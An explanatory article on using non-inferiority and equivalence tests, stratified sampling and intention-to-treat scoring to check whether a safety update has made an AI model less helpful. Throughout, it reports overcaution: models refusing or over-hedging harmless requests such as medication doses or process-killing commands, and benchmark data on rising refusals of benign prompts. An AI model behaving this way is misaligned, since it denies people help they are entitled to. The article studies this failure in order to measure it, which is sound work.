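# Showing that a safety update has not made an AI model less helpful in everyday use

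## Why finding no significant difference does not show that helpfulness held

Developers keep updating AI models after release. Many of these updates are safety-focused, meaning that their main purpose is to reduce harm. A safety-focused update might make a chatbot less likely to explain how to culture a pathogen or to follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page. But it might also make the chatbot worse at the recipes, spreadsheets, cover letters and bug fixes that most people use it for. Everyday helpfulness is how well a product handles these ordinary, benign requests. Before releasing an update, a developer will want to know whether everyday helpfulness has held up against the baseline, usually the version that the update would replace.

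If a developer runs both versions of the model on a sample of requests and finds no statistically significant difference in helpfulness, that does not show that users have lost nothing. Drug regulators reject the same reasoning in clinical trials and ask for a non-inferiority test instead. To apply this test to a model, the developer first sets the largest loss of helpfulness it will accept, called the margin, and then checks whether the data rule out a loss that large.

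### What an update can cost ordinary users

Safety updates come in three common kinds. One is retraining, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Developers typically train the model on examples of refusing harmful requests, or reward it for refusing them. The model may then also refuse harmless requests, such as how to kill a frozen process on a Linux server or which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. This is called over-refusal. Retraining can also weaken unrelated abilities, so that the model still answers but writes worse code or less detailed summaries.

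System instructions are text that the developer places before every conversation, normally hidden from the user. A developer can change them in an afternoon without changing the model's weights. When new instructions make a model less helpful, it is usually because the model hedges more. For example, after an instruction to take care with medical matters, a parent who asks about a dose of children's paracetamol may get a paragraph of caveats and advice to see a doctor, where the baseline gave the dose on the packet.

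An added filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that screens requests or answers and flags the ones that look dangerous. The product may then block the flagged request or send it to a less capable model, an arrangement called fallback. With fallback, the user gets no refusal and may notice only that the work is worse than it was last week.

A retrained model will usually succeed on some requests that the baseline failed, and these gains partly offset its losses in any overall score. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term "negative flip" for an answer that was right under the old version and wrong under the new one, and notes that such flips can occur even while aggregate performance improves.

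### The ordinary significance test

Suppose a developer samples 500 everyday requests, gives each one to both the baseline and the updated version, and grades every answer as a success or a failure. This is a paired comparison because both versions answer the same requests. Each version succeeds on 400 requests, or 80%, but not on the same 400. The updated version fails on 30 requests that the baseline handled and succeeds on 30 that the baseline failed. The discordance rate is the share of requests on which one version succeeds and the other fails, which here is 60 out of 500, or 12%.

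The 500 requests matter only as a guide to the millions that users will send. Write *d* for the true difference across all everyday requests, the updated version's success rate minus the baseline's, so that a negative *d* is a loss. Nobody can observe *d* directly. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim about *d* that the analyst retains unless the data would be very improbable if it were true. In the ordinary test the null hypothesis is that there is no difference at all:

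H₀: *d* = 0, against H₁: *d* ≠ 0.

The analyst then calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant, and the analyst rejects the null hypothesis. The usual test for paired successes and failures is McNemar's test, which ignores the requests on which the versions agree and compares the number of losses with the number of gains. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Thirty losses and thirty gains are an even split, so the p-value is 1, the highest possible value.

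A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a type II error is retaining a false one. In the ordinary test, a type I error is a false alarm, in which the developer blames a harmless update for a loss, and a type II error is a missed loss. The 0.05 threshold limits false alarms to one in twenty tests of harmless updates, but it does not limit missed losses. How often those occur depends on the test's power, which is the chance that the test reaches its intended conclusion given a stated true difference. In the ordinary test, power is the chance of detecting a loss of a given size, and it grows with the number of requests and the size of the loss.

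A non-significant result can therefore mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the sample was too small or too variable to reveal one, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “non-significant” results*. The p-value cannot show which is true. More generally, Halsey (2025) notes in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that conventional p-values can count against the null hypothesis but never in its favour. *Statistical significance and its critics* defends significance tests against proposals to abandon them, and this limitation is no reason to do so. The mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof of the null hypothesis. That rule is not part of the test, and it would have a high rate of type II errors.

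### Why a small sample favours release

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the update did no harm, so anyone who claims the model got worse has to prove it, and that takes a large sample. But the developer chooses the sample size, and normally wants to release the model. An evaluation on a hundred requests can easily miss a real drop in helpfulness, whether the developer kept it small on purpose or was just in a hurry.

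The table gives the approximate chance of releasing an update that causes a true 2-point drop in the success rate, when the margin is also 2 percentage points and the versions disagree on 12% of requests, as above. It compares two release rules. One is to release if the ordinary test finds no significant difference. The other is to release only if a non-inferiority test, run at the 5% level, rules out a loss of 2 points.

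| Requests tested | Ordinary rule releases, true loss of 2 points | Non-inferiority rule releases, true loss of 2 points | Non-inferiority rule releases, no true loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 5% | 14% |
| 500 | 75% | 5% | 36% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 5% | 99% |

If a developer releases an update whenever a test finds no significant difference, testing less makes it more likely to release one that harms helpfulness. Under the non-inferiority rule, the chance of releasing such an update stays at one in twenty whatever the sample size. The main risk of testing too little is then to the developer, who will usually fail to clear an update that did no damage.

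Replication research has the same problem. Several large projects counted a replication as a success when neither the original experiment nor the repeat found a significant result. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Replication of null results* that anyone can almost always achieve this kind of "success" by keeping the samples small enough.

Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of equivalence. Greene and colleagues examined 88 medical reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, 59 of the 88 (67%) claimed equivalence after an ordinary test came out non-significant, and only 23% used a suitable test with a boundary fixed beforehand. The closest figures for AI concern compression, which shrinks a model so that it costs less to run. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh,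 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance. The sample is small and the updates were not safety updates, but the claim has the same form, that a model was changed without losing anything of value.

A non-significant result does carry information if the sample is large. At 5,000 requests, the ordinary test would miss a 2-point loss only about 2% of the time. But the test's power can only be calculated for a specific size of loss, and once the developer has chosen the size the test should catch, they have in effect set a margin and may as well test against it directly. The ordinary test is also poorly suited to this purpose, because with 5,000 requests it would flag a 1-point loss about half the time, although a 2-point margin permits that loss.

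### The non-inferiority test and the equivalence test

A better test reverses the burden of proof. It cannot do so by making "the versions differ" the null hypothesis and trying to prove exact equality, since, as *Through the looking glass* notes, only an infinite sample could establish that. Statisticians therefore bring in the margin, *m*. The hypotheses of the non-inferiority test are:

The null hypothesis, H₀: *d* ≤ −*m*, is that the update reduces helpfulness by at least the margin. The alternative, H₁: *d* > −*m*, is that the update reduces helpfulness by less than the margin, leaves it unchanged, or improves it.

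A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the update reduces helpfulness by at least the margin, and the developer must produce evidence that it does not. A type I error in this test means declaring the update non-inferior when its true loss is at least as large as the margin. The conventional 5% limit on type I errors therefore protects users from an update that loses too much helpfulness, whereas in the ordinary test it protects the developer from a false alarm. A type II error means holding back an update that was good enough, and the developer can reduce that risk by testing more requests.

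With an equivalence test the developer checks for a difference as large as the margin in either direction:

H₀: *d* ≤ −*m* or *d* ≥ *m*, against H₁: −*m* < *d* < *m*.

The standard procedure for showing equivalence is two one-sided tests, or TOST. The analyst tests separately against a loss of *m* and a gain of *m*, and declares equivalence only after rejecting both. A non-inferiority test is the half of TOST that tests against a loss, and it needs fewer participants for the same power, according to *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*.

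Analysts usually read both tests from a confidence interval, a range of values for *d* calculated from the sample. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that if researchers repeated a study many times in the same way, about 95% of the resulting 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. *Null regions* gives a rule that covers every test of this family. The result is significant only if the whole interval lies outside the null region, the set of values that the null hypothesis covers. To show non-inferiority, the whole interval must lie above −*m*, so only its lower end matters. To show equivalence, it must lie between −*m* and *m*. An interval that crosses the margin fails the test even if its midpoint meets the requirement.

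These methods came from drug trials. When an effective and important treatment is available, doctors often cannot ethically give half the patients a placebo, so they compare the new drug with the established one and try to show that the new drug is not much worse. ICH E9, the international guideline on trial statistics that the US FDA publishes, calls it "inappropriate" to conclude equivalence or non-inferiority from a test that finds no significant difference.

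The parallel with a model update is close but not exact. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft for consultation, distinguishes two purposes of a non-inferiority comparison of efficacy and treats comparisons of side effects separately. Most often, a drug's sponsor wants to show indirectly that the drug beats a placebo, and it need not be as good as the established treatment. Less often, the sponsor wants to show that the drug is not worse than that treatment by more than an acceptable amount. A decision to release a model update fits the less common purpose, because users already have the baseline. Showing that the updated version is better than no chatbot would do little to reassure them.

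Non-inferiority is usually the right test for a release, because nobody would hold back a safer model for also being more helpful. Trial statisticians reached the same view about drugs. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) notes that non-inferiority trials were once called "clinical equivalence trials". But a new drug that beats the old one is not equivalent to it, and the trial only needs to show that the new drug is not unacceptably worse. Equivalence is the right test less often, when the two versions must be interchangeable. For example, a company that moves a model to cheaper hardware expects no change, so an unexplained gain would be as good a reason to investigate as a loss.

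### The 500 requests again

The sample of 500 requests showed no net change and a p-value of 1. Suppose the developer had fixed a margin of 2 points before looking. To find the interval it needs the standard error, which measures how far the observed difference would typically stray from the true one through the luck of which requests came up. With *b* requests lost, *c* gained and *n* tested, the standard error of the paired difference is

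√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

With 30 lost, 30 gained and 500 tested, the standard error is √60 / 500, or 1.55 percentage points. A one-sided 95% bound lies 1.645 standard errors below the observed difference. That difference is zero, so the bound is 0 − 1.645 × 1.55, or about −2.5 points. The update has not passed, because the data are compatible with a loss of up to about 2.5 points, which is more than the margin allows.

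A loss of 2.5 points would mean a net increase of one failure for every forty requests users send. In a product that handles a million requests a day, that is 25,000 extra failures daily. If a developer reported only that both versions scored 80%, with no significant difference between them, the report would be accurate but would not rule out a loss of this size.

Thirty losses offset by thirty gains is a realistic result. Singh compared compressed and original models on 1,707 pairings of model and task. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 pairings, but in 128 of those they got different items right. Such cancellation affects individual users, and it also widens the interval, because the standard error depends on how often the versions disagree. If the same 500 requests had produced 5 losses and 5 gains, the net difference would still have been zero, but the lower bound would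 have been about −1.0 point and the update would have passed.

The 5% level is a convention that not everyone shares. Singh uses 5%, which corresponds to a two-sided 90% interval. The European Medicines Agency and the FDA ask for a two-sided 95% interval, which limits false passes to 2.5%. With the wider interval, the bound in the example moves out to −3.0 points, so a developer with a 3-point margin who passes comfortably at the 5% level would be almost exactly at the limit. Developers have to set both the level and the margin before they see the results.

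An equivalence test with a margin of 2 points could not have passed here. The 90% interval extends 2.5 points on either side of the observed difference, so it is 5 points wide and cannot fit between −2 and +2. The non-inferiority test could have passed if the updated version had gained about three or four more requests than it lost, at about the same discordance rate.

The failed test does not show that the update did damage, just as finding no significant difference does not show that helpfulness held. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of language models as essay graders, compares five pairs of model versions on a measure of how well grades agree. None of the five passes the equivalence test. In four of them the 90% interval excludes zero, which shows that agreement changed. In the fifth, a pair of Llama models, the interval runs from −0.013 to +0.030, so the result is inconclusive.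 The result from the 500 requests is inconclusive in the same way. The sensible response is to test more requests before either releasing the update on the basis of the zero result or announcing that it made the model worse.

### Differences that are detectable and still acceptable

With very large samples, the ordinary test has the opposite problem, because an effect far too small to matter can come out as significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for this to happen. It therefore used equivalence tests and reported the tightest margin that the data would support. For the 500 requests, that margin would be 2.5 points. Publishing it is useful because readers can compare it with the margin they would accept. The developer should still fix a margin in advance, because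 a developer who has already seen the 2.5 may then decide that 3 points is acceptable.

A result can thus be both significantly worse and non-inferior. In one of the FDA's hypothetical trials, the interval lies wholly on the side that favours the old drug, so the new drug is significantly worse, but it passes because the interval stops short of the margin. In another, the two drugs do equally well, but the new drug fails because the interval extends past the margin. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, admits that such outcomes look odd and suggests keeping statistical and practical significance apart, because a difference may be real and still, with sufficient certainty, too small to be important.

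*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses computer-generated logic puzzles in English and Korean to test whether language models do equally well when only the language of the puzzle changes. The equivalence margin, set beforehand, was 10 percentage points in either direction. Three of the puzzle types used identical underlying puzzles in both languages, which gave 900 paired items for each of 12 models. McNemar's test found a significant difference between the languages for four models, with gaps of 2.4 to 4.8 points, yet all 12 models passed the equivalence test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the widest gap, 4.8 points in favour of English. The published test results imply a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 8 points for that gap, which excludes zero but stays inside the margin.

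Two things weaken the example a little. First, Choi and colleagues corrected their twelve equivalence tests for multiple comparisons, but not their McNemar tests. The smallest McNemar p-value was 0.01, so none of the four differences would have remained significant with the same correction. Second, their margin of 10 points is wide. They took it from the tolerance they had used to tune the puzzles' difficulty, which is sensible for a benchmark, but a product that failed on an extra tenth of everyday requests would be obviously worse.

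If we treat the Korean puzzles as the updated version and apply a margin of 2 points, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 3.1 would all fail, because their observed losses alone exceed the margin. The fourth model, EXAONE-4.0, did 3.2 points better in Korean and would pass a non-inferiority test but fail an equivalence test.

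## Choosing the requests, the baseline and the system to test

A non-inferiority result holds only for the things the developer compared. The Korean and English puzzles can show that a model reasons about as well in one language as in the other, but they give no hint of whether a chatbot still helps with a tenancy dispute. Before setting a margin, the developer should write down which two versions it is comparing, on which surface (the app, for instance, or the API, the programming interface through which other companies use the model), for which users and over which requests. Trial statisticians call such a statement an estimand. For a consumer chatbot it might run as follows:

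*The app as adults on consumer plans will get it from 1 December, with its new instructions, filters and fallback, against the app as they had it on 30 November, over the kinds of request they sent in November, with every request scored on what the user received.*

It is tempting to drop parts of this, because the comparison gets easier to run each time.

### The whole product or the bare model

The bare model is the weights alone, without the developer's system instructions, filters or fallback. Ordinary users interact only with the product built around it.

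Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology filters and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Anthropic's own results for the previous pair, version 5.1, show a gap of 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The filters caused that loss on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, so comparing only the weights would have shown no difference.

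How a filter works also affects what users get. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the filters on its Opus 5 and 5.5 models check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a harmless question can trigger a filter because of an attached document. The app then switches the conversation to a less capable model until the user changes it back. Switching is off by default on the API, so a flagged request that would get a weaker answer in the app gets no answer there. A developer that serves both app users and API customers needs separate results for each group.

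Once the whole product has shown a loss, testing its parts separately helps to find the cause. The developer starts from the baseline and swaps in the new weights, the new instructions or the new filter, one at a time. Anthropic's re-release of Fable 5 in July 2026 came close to this, since it added a cybersecurity filter and, according to paddo, left the weights unchanged. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the score on a software engineering benchmark fell by roughly 10 points, to 54.8%. Almost all of the loss was in debugging from the records of running systems, where the score dropped from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on integration tasks dropped by only 2 points. A developer with that result would check how the filter treats debugging requests before spending money on retraining.

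Mercor also calls the model's performance on professional-services tasks "statistically flat", with 243 of 480 tasks solved after the update and 246 before. But if the two versions had different results on a tenth of those tasks, the one-sided 95% bound would be about −3 points, so a developer with a 2-point margin could not have passed the update on this evidence.

Testing each part of an update separately does not show how the whole product will perform. If retraining alone loses 2% of requests and a new filter alone loses 2%, the product may lose 4%, or only 2% if the filter blocks the same requests the retrained model would refuse. The release decision should therefore rest on tests of the assembled product.

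### Which version to use as the baseline

The re-released Fable 5 scored roughly 10 points below its June version and 9.5 points above Opus 4.8, an older and weaker Anthropic model. Both comparisons are correct, but the safety update was the new filter, so the June version is the baseline for measuring how much the filter lowered the score.

Choosing a baseline is harder when a developer launches a more capable model and a stricter filter on the same day. Comparing the new product with the previous one shows whether users are worse off overall, but a gain in ability can hide a large loss from the filter. Comparing the new model with and without its filter shows how much help the filter takes away. If each update is compared only with the release before it, small losses can also build up unnoticed.

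The developer should run both versions afresh, in the same week and with the same tools and settings, whichever baseline it picks. Old scores are a poor substitute because search results change, and the model that answers rerouted requests may change too. The developer can also retune a filter without renaming the product, so the test record should include the filter configuration as well as the version of the weights.

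### How far benchmarks lie from ordinary use

Developers have plenty of test questions, but few resemble what people ask. OpenAI uses a language model to sort a million consumer ChatGPT messages a month by topic. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, examined the files OpenAI released in October. In September 2026, practical guidance (including how-to advice, tutoring and fitness questions) made up 28.1% of requests, writing 21.4%, and technical help (programming, mathematics and data analysis) 4.6%. A year earlier, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, writing and seeking information together accounted for nearly 80% of conversations.

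Benchmarks contain a very different mix of requests from everyday use. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents onto 1,016 American occupations. The tasks are heavily concentrated in programming, while most employment and economic value are in other fields. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, derived six common uses of chatbots from a survey of Danish workers and more than four million prompts to Claude. They identified well-matched benchmarks for four of the six. The mismatch exists even within a single subject. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) finds that climate benchmarks emphasise science and looking up facts, whereas users want broader knowledge they can apply.

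A safety update could make a product worse at most of what people use it for without lowering its scores on the developer's usual benchmarks. Conversely, a filter that mainly catches graduate-level biology will sharply lower scores on a science benchmark but barely affect ordinary users.

The 4.6% for technical help does not apply to every product. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only plans that individuals manage, and OpenAI warns that it likely underrepresents business and technical use. It excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose developers would want a sample made up mostly of code. The mix of uses also changes quickly. Rijo puts technical help at 13.5% and writing at 34.1% in July 2024, so a test set that matched traffic then would now give technical help almost three times its proper weight.

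### Where to get typical requests

The best source of test requests is the product's own recent traffic. The developer can restrict the sample to users who allow such use of their data, remove names and account details, and have a model sort the messages so that no employee reads them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often new models would misbehave after launch. Its sample excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API and Codex traffic, and all conversations with attached files. According to the paper, its estimates best represent the traffic that remained.

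Those exclusions would matter a good deal in a test of helpfulness, because people attach leases and blood test results, and a filter that reads attachments has more chances to make mistakes. Some exclusions are avoidable. For example, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, drew a combined 15 million de-identified interactions from the Gemini app, Google's AI search mode and Google's API.

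Outside researchers rarely have access to a developer's user traffic, so they rely on public sets of conversations. WildChat contains conversations from people who received free access to a chatbot in return for letting researchers record what they and the chatbot wrote. *ShareChat* (2025) gathers conversations that people had shared publicly, and one of its analyses covers 101,989 conversations with ChatGPT but only 946 with Claude. People are probably less likely to share conversations about private matters, such as debt or a rash. Developers may also have trained their models on these sets, so a model might do better on them than on new requests.

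A developer can also write test prompts or have a model simulate users. Written prompts are the practical way to cover attachments, rare topics and anything else missing from the traffic sample. But whoever writes them also decides how common each kind of request is, so the results can't measure how much an average user has lost. Simulated users behave differently from real ones. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of AI customer service agents, the simulated conversations were substantially longer than the real ones, in both words and turns. Written and simulated requests are best used as a supplement to real traffic, with each kind of request weighted by how common it is in that traffic.

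### Sampling by topic and weighting back to traffic

Over-refusal is most likely on sensitive subjects such as medicines and the law, which make up a small part of traffic. *State of the Prompt*, a Rutgers University analysis of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a volunteer panel in the United States, puts health at 10.2% of conversations and politics, government and law at 7.8%. A simple random sample of 1,000 requests would contain only about 100 on health, too few to measure a loss of helpfulness on that subject precisely.

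Stratified sampling deals with this. The developer divides traffic into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The developer deliberately gives the sensitive groups a larger share of the sample than they have of the traffic. In the following invented example, the developer tests 1,000 requests, half of them on sensitive subjects.

| Stratum | Share of traffic | Requests tested | Lost | Gained | Change in success rate |
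|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 10% | 300 | 30 | 12 | −6.0 points |
| Law and politics | 8% | 200 | 14 | 6 | −4.0 points |
| Everything else | 82% | 500 | 21 | 19 | −0.4 points |

Across the whole test the updated version lost 65 requests and gained 37, a net loss of 2.8 points. But users do not spend half their time on health, law and politics. To estimate the loss in everyday use, the developer multiplies each stratum's change by its share of traffic and adds the results:

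0.10 × (−6.0) + 0.08 × (−4.0) + 0.82 × (−0.4) = −1.2 points.

The standard error of the weighted total uses the same weights. It is √(Σ*w*²*s*²), where *w* is a stratum's share of traffic and *s* is the standard error of its change, which comes to about 1.1 points here. The lower bound is −1.2 − 1.645 × 1.1, or about −3.0 points, so the update would fail with a 2-point margin. Oversampling the strata where damage is likely makes the total slightly less precise but the results for those strata much more precise. If the developer had sampled in proportion to traffic, the standard error of the total would have been about 0.9 points, but that of the health result would have risen from 2.1 points to 3.7.

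The answer also depends on how the developer defines the strata. Rutgers University reports that health accounts for 10.2% of conversations, or 22% when a classifier reads every conversation and emotional support counts as health. If health has a weight of 22% in the example and the 6-point loss holds across the wider category, the weighted loss grows from 1.2 points to 1.9. Choosing between these definitions after seeing the results could therefore move the estimate by more than half a point, so the developer needs to set the strata and their weights in advance, like the margin.

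The developer must also decide whether to give equal weight to each message, conversation or user. Rijo's shares refer to single messages and those from Rutgers to whole conversations, and neither gives each user equal weight. If every request has equal weight, a person who sends two hundred messages a day has two hundred times the influence of someone who sends one. That is reasonable for measuring how often the product fails, but the developer should weight by user to measure how many people get worse help.

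### Requests in the middle of a conversation

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), an analysis of WildChat, finds that conversations average 1.08 turns for creating an image and 1.35 for translation, and are longer for learning, advice and personal reflection. Testing only the first answer therefore covers nearly everything in a translation request, but it can mislead for advice, because a user may be able to persuade the model to answer after an unnecessary refusal.

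In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 398 questions that look harmful but have an innocent purpose, such as how to impersonate a celebrity on social media, asked for a marketing course. For each question, they listed the harmless information the user needed. The models' first answers covered between 10.5% and 37.6% of this checklist. When simulated users explained themselves, coverage over the whole conversation rose to between 37.0% and 75.2%. A single-turn test cannot distinguish a model that helps after one clarification from one that never does. But a developer who scores only the end of the conversation ignores the user's effort in getting there, and many real users will give up first.

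A developer can avoid simulating users by replaying logged conversations with the old version. The updated version receives a conversation up to a chosen user message, including the old version's answers, and the developer scores its reply. This is inexpensive and keeps the comparison paired, but it tends to hide losses that build up over a conversation, because the user's later messages followed the old version's answers. Suppose a user asked about a medicine, the old version told them the dose, and they then asked whether to take it with food. If the updated version would have refused the first question, the user might never have asked the second, but the replay still scores its reply to the second as if the refusal had not happened. The replay would also miss the effect of a filter that is triggered by the first message and moves the user to a weaker model for the next nine.

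A workable compromise is to score answers to first messages from the traffic sample, use replay for later messages, and run a smaller set of simulated conversations in which each version continues from its own earlier answers. Only a trial on live users removes the problem.

The baseline also influenced which conversations people started. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) finds that participants began with a narrow set of uses and gradually moved on to more sensitive ones, including health and mental health. Users who were refused help with a subject may have stopped asking about it, and last month's traffic would then understate how much they want that help.

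### Blocked, rerouted and unfinished requests

For a release decision, it is a serious mistake to leave out test requests that end in a block, a fallback, a refusal or half an answer. An analyst who wants to measure how well the updated model answers may be inclined to do this. Clinical trials have long had to deal with a version of the same mistake.

Dropping blocked requests from the comparison leaves out cases where the safety update made the model less helpful. A per-protocol analysis of a clinical trial has the same problem, because it keeps only the patients who took the treatment as planned. If a drug makes some people so ill that they stop taking it, the analysis leaves out the people it harmed. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by keeping all patients in the groups to which they were randomly assigned, whatever they did afterwards.

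Suppose the baseline succeeds on 800 of 1,000 everyday requests. The updated version adds a filter that flags 50 of the 1,000, including 40 that the baseline succeeded on. Each version succeeds on 760 of the other 950.

| Treatment of the 50 flagged requests | Baseline | Updated version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst drops them for both versions | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0.0 points |
| Product blocks them, analyst counts them as failures | 80.0% | 76.0% | −4.0 points |
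| Product reroutes them, weaker model succeeds on 30 | 80.0% | 79.0% | −1.0 point |

If the versions disagree on 50 of the remaining 950 requests, with each version doing better on half of them, an analyst who drops the flagged requests gets a lower bound of about −1.2 points, so the update passes with a 2-point margin. But if the product blocks flagged requests, the observed loss is 4 points, and a larger sample would only make the false pass look more certain.

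Each request's score should reflect what the user received. A blocked request counts as a failure, and a request rerouted to a weaker model gets the score that model's answer deserves. A cut-off answer or a timeout counts against the product if users would have run into it too.

Faults in the test equipment need different treatment. In a non-inferiority trial, patients who stop taking either drug make the two groups look more alike, which helps the new drug pass, so trial statisticians do not automatically consider an intention-to-treat analysis safe. Likewise, if the grading software crashes on a random tenth of requests and the analyst scores them as failures for both versions, a true loss of 2 points will appear as 1.8. The developer should rerun those requests on both versions.

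The test needs logs that show what happened to each request, and the default logs may not. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes a refusal by a filter, which carries its own marker, from a refusal by the model, which arrives as ordinary text. Anthropic's documentation also explains that a filter refusal comes back as a technically successful response, so a developer who counts only error messages will miss it. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, records which model produced each answer. But UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that without fallback, a refused task typically scores zero and looks just like a genuine failure. The overall score can treat refusals and failures alike, but the developer needs to tell them apart to fix either.

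In June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters that rerouted flagged prompts to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how this complicated testing for outside evaluators. Anthropic's own apps recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had been grading. Some aimed for a "pure" score for Fable 5 alone, while others aimed for a "practical" score of the answers users would receive, whichever model produced them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed its secret questions.

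The testing company Vals AI published scores under both rules. The table combines its June results with its results for the version released in September, which come from *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

| Model and test | Fallback answers scored normally | Fallback answers counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
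| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

The first column of scores is close to what an app user gets, and the second is close to what an API customer gets without setting up a fallback. The correct score depends on which surface the developer named at the start. The gap between the columns depends almost entirely on the requests. On SRE Bench, 195 of 262 tasks needed a fallback model, while the overall index hardly changed in June.

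To measure how rerouting affects the pass rate, the developer needs the baseline's score on the same flagged tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed by itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 had stepped in. The 5.2-point difference can't be attributed to rerouting, because the two figures come from different tasks, and the flagged ones may have been harder or easier to begin with.

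Reports of how often fallback happens should also state what they count and which requests they cover. Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its general index for Fable 5, while Anthropic had reported it in under 5% of sessions. On a benchmark of real-world work tasks, Artificial Analysis found 2%. For Fable 5.1, it measured fallback as a share of output text instead and got about 4%. A session can contain dozens of requests, so a developer whose test counts requests should report the share of everyday requests that its filters block or reroute.

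## Choosing measures of helpfulness that can register a loss

A blocked request is easy to score because the user got nothing. But most requests get an answer, so the developer also needs to measure how good those answers are. If that measure does not fall when answers get worse, the update will pass even if it has made the model much less helpful.

Trial statisticians call an evaluation's ability to detect a real difference its assay sensitivity. Suppose a company compares a new antidepressant with a placebo in a superiority test, which is meant to show that one treatment beats another. If its questionnaire barely responds to changes in mood, both groups will score alike, and the company will fail to show that the drug works even if it does. Now suppose the company uses the same questionnaire in a non-inferiority test, which is meant to show that the drug is no worse than an established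 one. The groups will score alike again, but this time the drug will pass. It would pass even if the tablets contained only sugar, because the questionnaire is too insensitive to reveal the difference.

Under ICH E10, the international guideline on control groups that the FDA publishes, researchers judge a non-inferiority trial's assay sensitivity, meaning its ability to detect that one treatment is less effective than another, by historical evidence that trials can detect the drug's effects and by whether the new trial is run properly. Few measures of chatbot helpfulness have such a history, so developers have to test for themselves whether a measure can detect a loss of helpfulness.

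### Refusal rates

Refusals are the easiest loss to count. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes the two best-known benchmarks. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. In tests, models often refused them because of alarming words rather than what the user wanted. OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts in ten categories.

Current models answer most of the prompts in over-refusal test suites. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test suites and found the classic over-refusal suites "close to saturated". *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that even Qwen3-8B, a small open model, complied with between 84% and 96% of the prompts in five over-refusal suites without further training.

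A saturated refusal test, on which the model refuses almost no prompts, can miss a loss of helpfulness. The refusal rate has plenty of room to rise, but the prompts have become too easy to reveal a moderate increase in caution. A model that readily explains how to kill a Python process would have to become far more cautious before it refused to. A safety update might make it refuse questions about drug interactions long before that.

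Newer benchmarks focus on areas where models still refuse. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that take spoken requests, and Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of the harmless ones. Refusal rates also changed with the system prompt, which is another reason to test with the product's own system prompt.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. Within each set, the task stays the same and only the target changes, from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen or toxin. On the harmless versions, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of the time, Opus 4.6 33.3% and Opus 4.7 76.6%. All three models refused every prompt in the most dangerous group, so Opus 4.7's extra refusals brought no gain there. The benchmark can register a loss of helpfulness, but protein design makes up very little of everyday use, so the 43-point increase can't be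 read as a loss of everyday helpfulness.

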